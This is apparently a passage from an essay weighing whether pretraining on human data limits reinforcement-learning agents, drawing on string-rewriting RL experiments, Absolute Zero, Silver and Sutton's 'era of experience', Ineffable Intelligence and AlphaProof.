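Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, watched new strategies form. In pretraining, their model learned rules for replacing short strings of letters with single letters, always applying one rule at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only for ending on the right letter in a valid format. Applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model has to find shortcuts. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a"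 in one step, which is a kind of step that never appeared in pretraining.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules are known, the team could check every step, and valid shortcuts accounted for the gain. In the theory section, rare strategies seemed out of reach when good play needed several unusual steps at once, which raises the question of how training overcame this.

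Suppose the model takes a valid shortcut in 1% of the places where one is possible, and a hard problem needs five. The chance of success is then one in 10 billion. Easier problems can be solved without shortcuts, but shortcuts still help a little. If each step is right 95% of the time, cutting a solution from ten steps to nine raises its success rate from 60% to 63%. Training on easy problems can therefore make shortcuts more common. Once the model takes half of them, it solves the hard problem about 3% of the time and starts to earn rewards on it. The model almost never produced the whole strategy at the start, but it used each shortcut often enough for training to reinforce it.

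Shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook the ordinary steps at about 12,500. Researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that reinforcement learning just made the model better at the rules it knew.

Comparing right answers with wrong ones also mattered. In a group of 16 answers with 4 correct, suppose an invalid step appears in 2 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones. With the weights given earlier, its total weight is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.8, so training makes the step rarer. A simpler method, which imitates only the correct answers, would copy the invalid step from two of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried that method, and it improved faster at first but then levelled off with many invalid steps.

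They report a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying Boolean circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The pretraining text may have contained such solutions, so the experiment with the artificial language is better evidence that a strategy was new.

### Results from 2026 on ordinary models

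Studies of full-sized models are beginning to show the same pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds that standard reinforcement learning leaves pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while training on problems at the edge of the model's ability raises it above the base model's. Both methods start from the same kind of model, so this difference would be hard to explain if starting from human data alone set the model's limit.

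Tool use may be another exception. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures success while varying how many attempts a model gets and how many times it can use tools such as a search engine. The trained model's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the reverse of the result in mathematics. Yet the paper attributes the gain to the trained model choosing more often among strategies that the base model already had, and making better use of the information it retrieved. As in the string-rewriting experiment, the trained model seems to have combined existing abilities in a way that the base model could not.

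The maximum answer length also affects learning. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines ξ = H/E[T], where H is the maximum answer length and E[T] is the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach its first correct solution. As ξ approaches zero, correct answers become so rare that the number of samples needed grows extremely large. Learning was most efficient with ξ between 1.5 and 2. An apparent ceiling on performance can therefore come from a token limit. R1-Zero's performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which is consistent with this, though the model may simply have had more room to finish its answers.

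None of these results settles the question for the strongest commercial models. Testing those models would require access to both the base and trained versions, thousands of samples per problem, and a way to check the reasoning.

### Models that set their own problems

Human data also enters through the training questions. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), which shares several researchers with Yue and colleagues' paper, the model writes its own questions. It proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the other two, such as the input from the program and the output. The only example it received was a program that returns its input.

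The model earns rewards for solving problems correctly and for proposing useful ones. The reward for proposing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves once in ten tries earns 0.9. This steers the model towards proposing problems at the edge of its ability, where Zhang and colleagues found the real gains.

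Training raised the average score of the 7-billion-weight version built on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model pretrained with an emphasis on code, from 40.2% to 50.4% on programming and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Zhao and colleagues' method still depended on human text because it requires a pretrained model, though it did not need human-written questions.

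The choice of starting model had a large effect. The same procedure added 13.2 points to the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coder, 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter one, and 3.2 points to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, which started at 16.0%. On LLaMA, training with human-written problems did slightly better than this procedure. These scores come from a single attempt at each test problem, so they can't show whether the trained models solved anything that their starting models couldn't. The proposer also gets no reward for problems that the model fails every time, including those it would have solved with more attempts.

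A true counterpart to AlphaGo Zero would learn language and reasoning by reinforcement learning from random weights. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes training small language agents, with up to 50 million weights, "from scratch". The agents start with random weights, but they imitate a larger language model's successful attempts before learning from reward, so they still learn indirectly from the human text used to train that model.

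Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-rewriting task would be a feasible setting for the missing experiment, which is to train an agent without pretraining. The task's vocabulary is tiny, and researchers could start with strings one step from the target and lengthen them in stages, as Straka and colleagues did with the distance between bases in Generals.io. They could then compare this agent's shortcuts with the pretrained model's, as in the matched runs proposed for Go.

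## What researchers argue about human data and superhuman AI

Researchers disagree about whether human data will limit AI in the long run. Their opinions are weaker evidence than the experiments, partly because they are based on the same results. David Silver, the best-known critic of human data, worked on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, so his conclusions don't independently confirm what those programs showed. He and others in the debate also run or fund companies that depend on the answer. Their arguments are still useful for open domains such as science and medicine, where nobody has run an experiment like AlphaGo Zero's.

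### Silver and Sutton's argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe three eras of AI. In the "era of simulation", programs mastered games through reinforcement learning. In the "era of human data", language models learned a wide range of tasks from text written by people. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience" to follow, in which agents learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

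One of their reasons is that strong models have already used most of the human data that could improve them, or soon will. Silver has also compared human data to a fossil fuel, which fits this claim. They write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no figures. They add that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from existing human data. These arguments concern pure imitation, which few people expect to go far beyond the humans it learns from.

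Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards is stronger. Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People who judge an answer before anyone has tried it can reward only ideas that already look good to them. Silver and Sutton say that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They recommend grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than grading the recipe without baking it.

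In the earlier Go example, suppose an expert scores the corner move 0.9 and the odd move 0.2. With a KL(new‖old) penalty of weight 0.1, training on these scores multiplies the odds of playing the odd move over the corner move by exp(−7), or about 0.001. If the reward is the result of the game instead, the odd move has an advantage of 0.1, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. If training resets the reference policy to the current policy after each round, ten rounds turn odds of 1 in 700 into about 31 to 1. Both agents start from the same human prior, but only the one trained on the expert's scores moves away from the best move.

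Silver and Sutton also think that human ways of reasoning can mislead an agent. They write that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Silver similarly argues that a model that learned only from people who believed the earth was flat would keep making the same mistake unless it could test the idea.

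These examples support testing inherited beliefs more than starting without them. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first. Suppose the flat-earth model gives a round earth a probability of one in a million, then makes independent observations that are each ten times as likely if the earth is round. After six observations the two theories are equally likely, and after eight the round earth has a probability of 99%. The inherited belief delays the model by a few observations. It becomes a lasting obstacle if the model never makes those observations, or if training rewards it for agreeing with people.

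Silver and Sutton also write that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and they suggest that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They want to combine the old game programs' ability to discover things with the breadth that language models gained from human text. They write that "human-centric" reinforcement learning can't take agents beyond existing human knowledge, but their argument for this is mainly about human judges. It doesn't show that starting from weights trained on human data limits an agent whose reward comes from the world.

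In a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, reported by Physics World, Silver gave a different reason for avoiding human knowledge. He said that supplying it leaves open AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". This reason could justify research without human data even if human data made every program stronger.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to act on these views. The company's approach goes further than the essay. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes reinforcement learning "from a clean base: no pre-training, no human data". Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* gives the company's thesis as "the ceiling on intelligence is human knowledge itself". According to EQT Ventures, another backer, the system would start with basic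 motor skills and go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics. Silver himself describes an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It was the largest seed round, or first major investment, raised by a European company up to then. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Ineffable then as a company with "grand ambitions and no product". In September, Ineffable confirmed that it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech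 Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, whose paper called human data "critical".

Sequoia Capital also writes that Silver "is proving" that agents trained purely from an environment can develop non-human strategies. AlphaGo Zero and Ataraxos have already shown this in games, but Ineffable's promise is about science and language. Only a technical result could show whether the method works there, not news of funding, staff and computers. If an Ineffable agent discovered new mathematics without human data, that would show that human data wasn't necessary. To show that human data was a limit, someone would have to give an agent pretrained on human data the same environment and computing budget and find that it did worse.

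### Why other researchers want to keep human data

The opposing argument is that trial and error in an open domain cannot get started without human knowledge. DeepMind made this case for StarCraft, and Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made it for Minecraft. For language models, DeepSeek, like Yue and colleagues, credits pretraining with enabling the model to produce correct answers that reinforcement learning can then reward.

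Silver and Sutton accept part of the case for human data. They write that the methods of the simulation era "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data offered a way to do so. They also acknowledge that strong human priors reduced the need for exploration, but they count this as a loss because researchers then neglected methods for exploring.

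Human knowledge is most useful where experience is slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can play Go far faster than people can. In drug development, Silver and Sutton concede, trials can't finish overnight, however well AI designs the drug. If a laboratory can test one material a week, and its knowledge of chemistry gives each test a one-in-20 chance of success, it should need about 20 weeks. If it picks materials at random with a one-in-a-million chance, it should need about 19,000 years, or 19 years with a thousand laboratories working in parallel. Human knowledge could also mislead the laboratory if the best materials are ones that chemists would never think of trying, but a random search would rarely find them either.

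A good simulator would avoid the delay, and Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn world models, as Dreamer did in Minecraft. Sutton's later work makes this look harder. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, set out a "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero's success is a poor guide to open domains, because the game of Go itself served as an exact simulator.

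Sutton also says there that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues' experiments don't establish this, because they mainly tested whether a network could still learn new things, not whether it kept its old skills.

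EQT Ventures cites evolution against the claim that learning must start from human data. Evolution had no intelligence to imitate and survival was its only feedback, yet it produced minds that can do mathematics. This is good evidence that such learning is possible, but it gives little reason to think a company has the resources to do it, because evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms acting in parallel.

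Many researchers expect human data and experience to work together. The Decoder reports that some people at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way, citing a discussion between DeepMind researcher Adam Brown and Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta. Developers now also train these models by reinforcement learning, so this view doesn't quite mean that human text is enough. Scale AI, which supplies training data and so benefits from continued demand for it, argues for combining learning from fixed datasets with the kind of self-generated understanding that AlphaGo had. AlphaGo itself used both, since it learned from human games before it began self-play.

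### How both sides use AlphaGo Zero

The description of Google DeepMind's podcast with Silver, *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), makes a similar mistake in the other direction. It says that AlphaGo and AlphaZero surpassed people through reinforcement learning "without prior human knowledge". This is true of AlphaZero, apart from the rules and the program's design, but the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned to predict human moves. Its victory shows that a program can start from human data and still beat the best players.

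Silver and Sutton write that agents lost the ability to discover their own knowledge when the field moved to human data, and they give AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go as an example of that ability. But AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both started from human games, and AlphaGo went on to play Move 37, while AlphaGo Master made the early 3-3 invasion popular. Silver and Sutton also list StarCraft II with Go and chess among the games that reinforcement learning mastered through self-play, though AlphaStar's agents started by imitating human play and were penalized throughout training for departing from it.

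The best evidence from Go for Silver's view is AlphaGo Zero's win over Master, although Master's handcrafted features and rollouts may account for part of the gap. AlphaGo Zero's lead over the network trained only on human games supports Silver and Sutton's claim about imitation "in isolation" but does little to support Ineffable's broader claim.

Defenders of pretraining on human data can fairly reply that Go is unusually well suited to learning from a random start. But that doesn't show that starting from human data would have made AlphaGo Zero stronger, or even that it would have done no harm. AlphaStar's ablation supports their side, but it shows only that human data was needed within a limited training budget.

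### AlphaProof

Mathematics is a better test than either game because it is open-ended, but a computer can still check some of the answers. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, so an agent can earn a reliable reward for an argument that no person would have thought of. This makes the reward grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense.

Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, or about a thousand for every human proof. By comparison, the original AlphaGo's policy network played about eight games against itself for every human game it had learned from. AlphaProof also had a further stage for the hardest problems, in which it adapted to the particular problem.

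At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together matched a silver medallist's score. The programs needed days of computation, whereas contestants get nine hours.

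Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as evidence for the "era of experience", and it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go well beyond the human examples it starts from. It doesn't support removing those examples, because the published result includes no comparison with a system trained without human proofs. AlphaProof also didn't go beyond people at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the organizers already had solutions to the problems and gold medallists scored higher. Silver and Sutton say that it learned to prove theorems in a manner "quite different" from human mathematicians, but they don't say how they measured the difference.

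A stronger test would be whether a program that started from human proofs could settle an open research question. A computer could confirm every step of a formal proof, but people would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the result is new.

If someone adds an extra condition when translating a conjecture into the formal language, the computer may accept a correct proof of a much easier statement. A theorem may also turn out to follow from a paper that few people have read.

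Even one important new theorem that passed these checks would show that starting from human data doesn't confine a program to what people already know. It would count against the thesis that Index Ventures attributes to Ineffable, if the thesis is that any human data imposes a ceiling. It would be compatible with Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards, particularly if the program's reward came from a proof checker. It would not show whether a program that never saw human proofs could have found the same theorem, or a better one.
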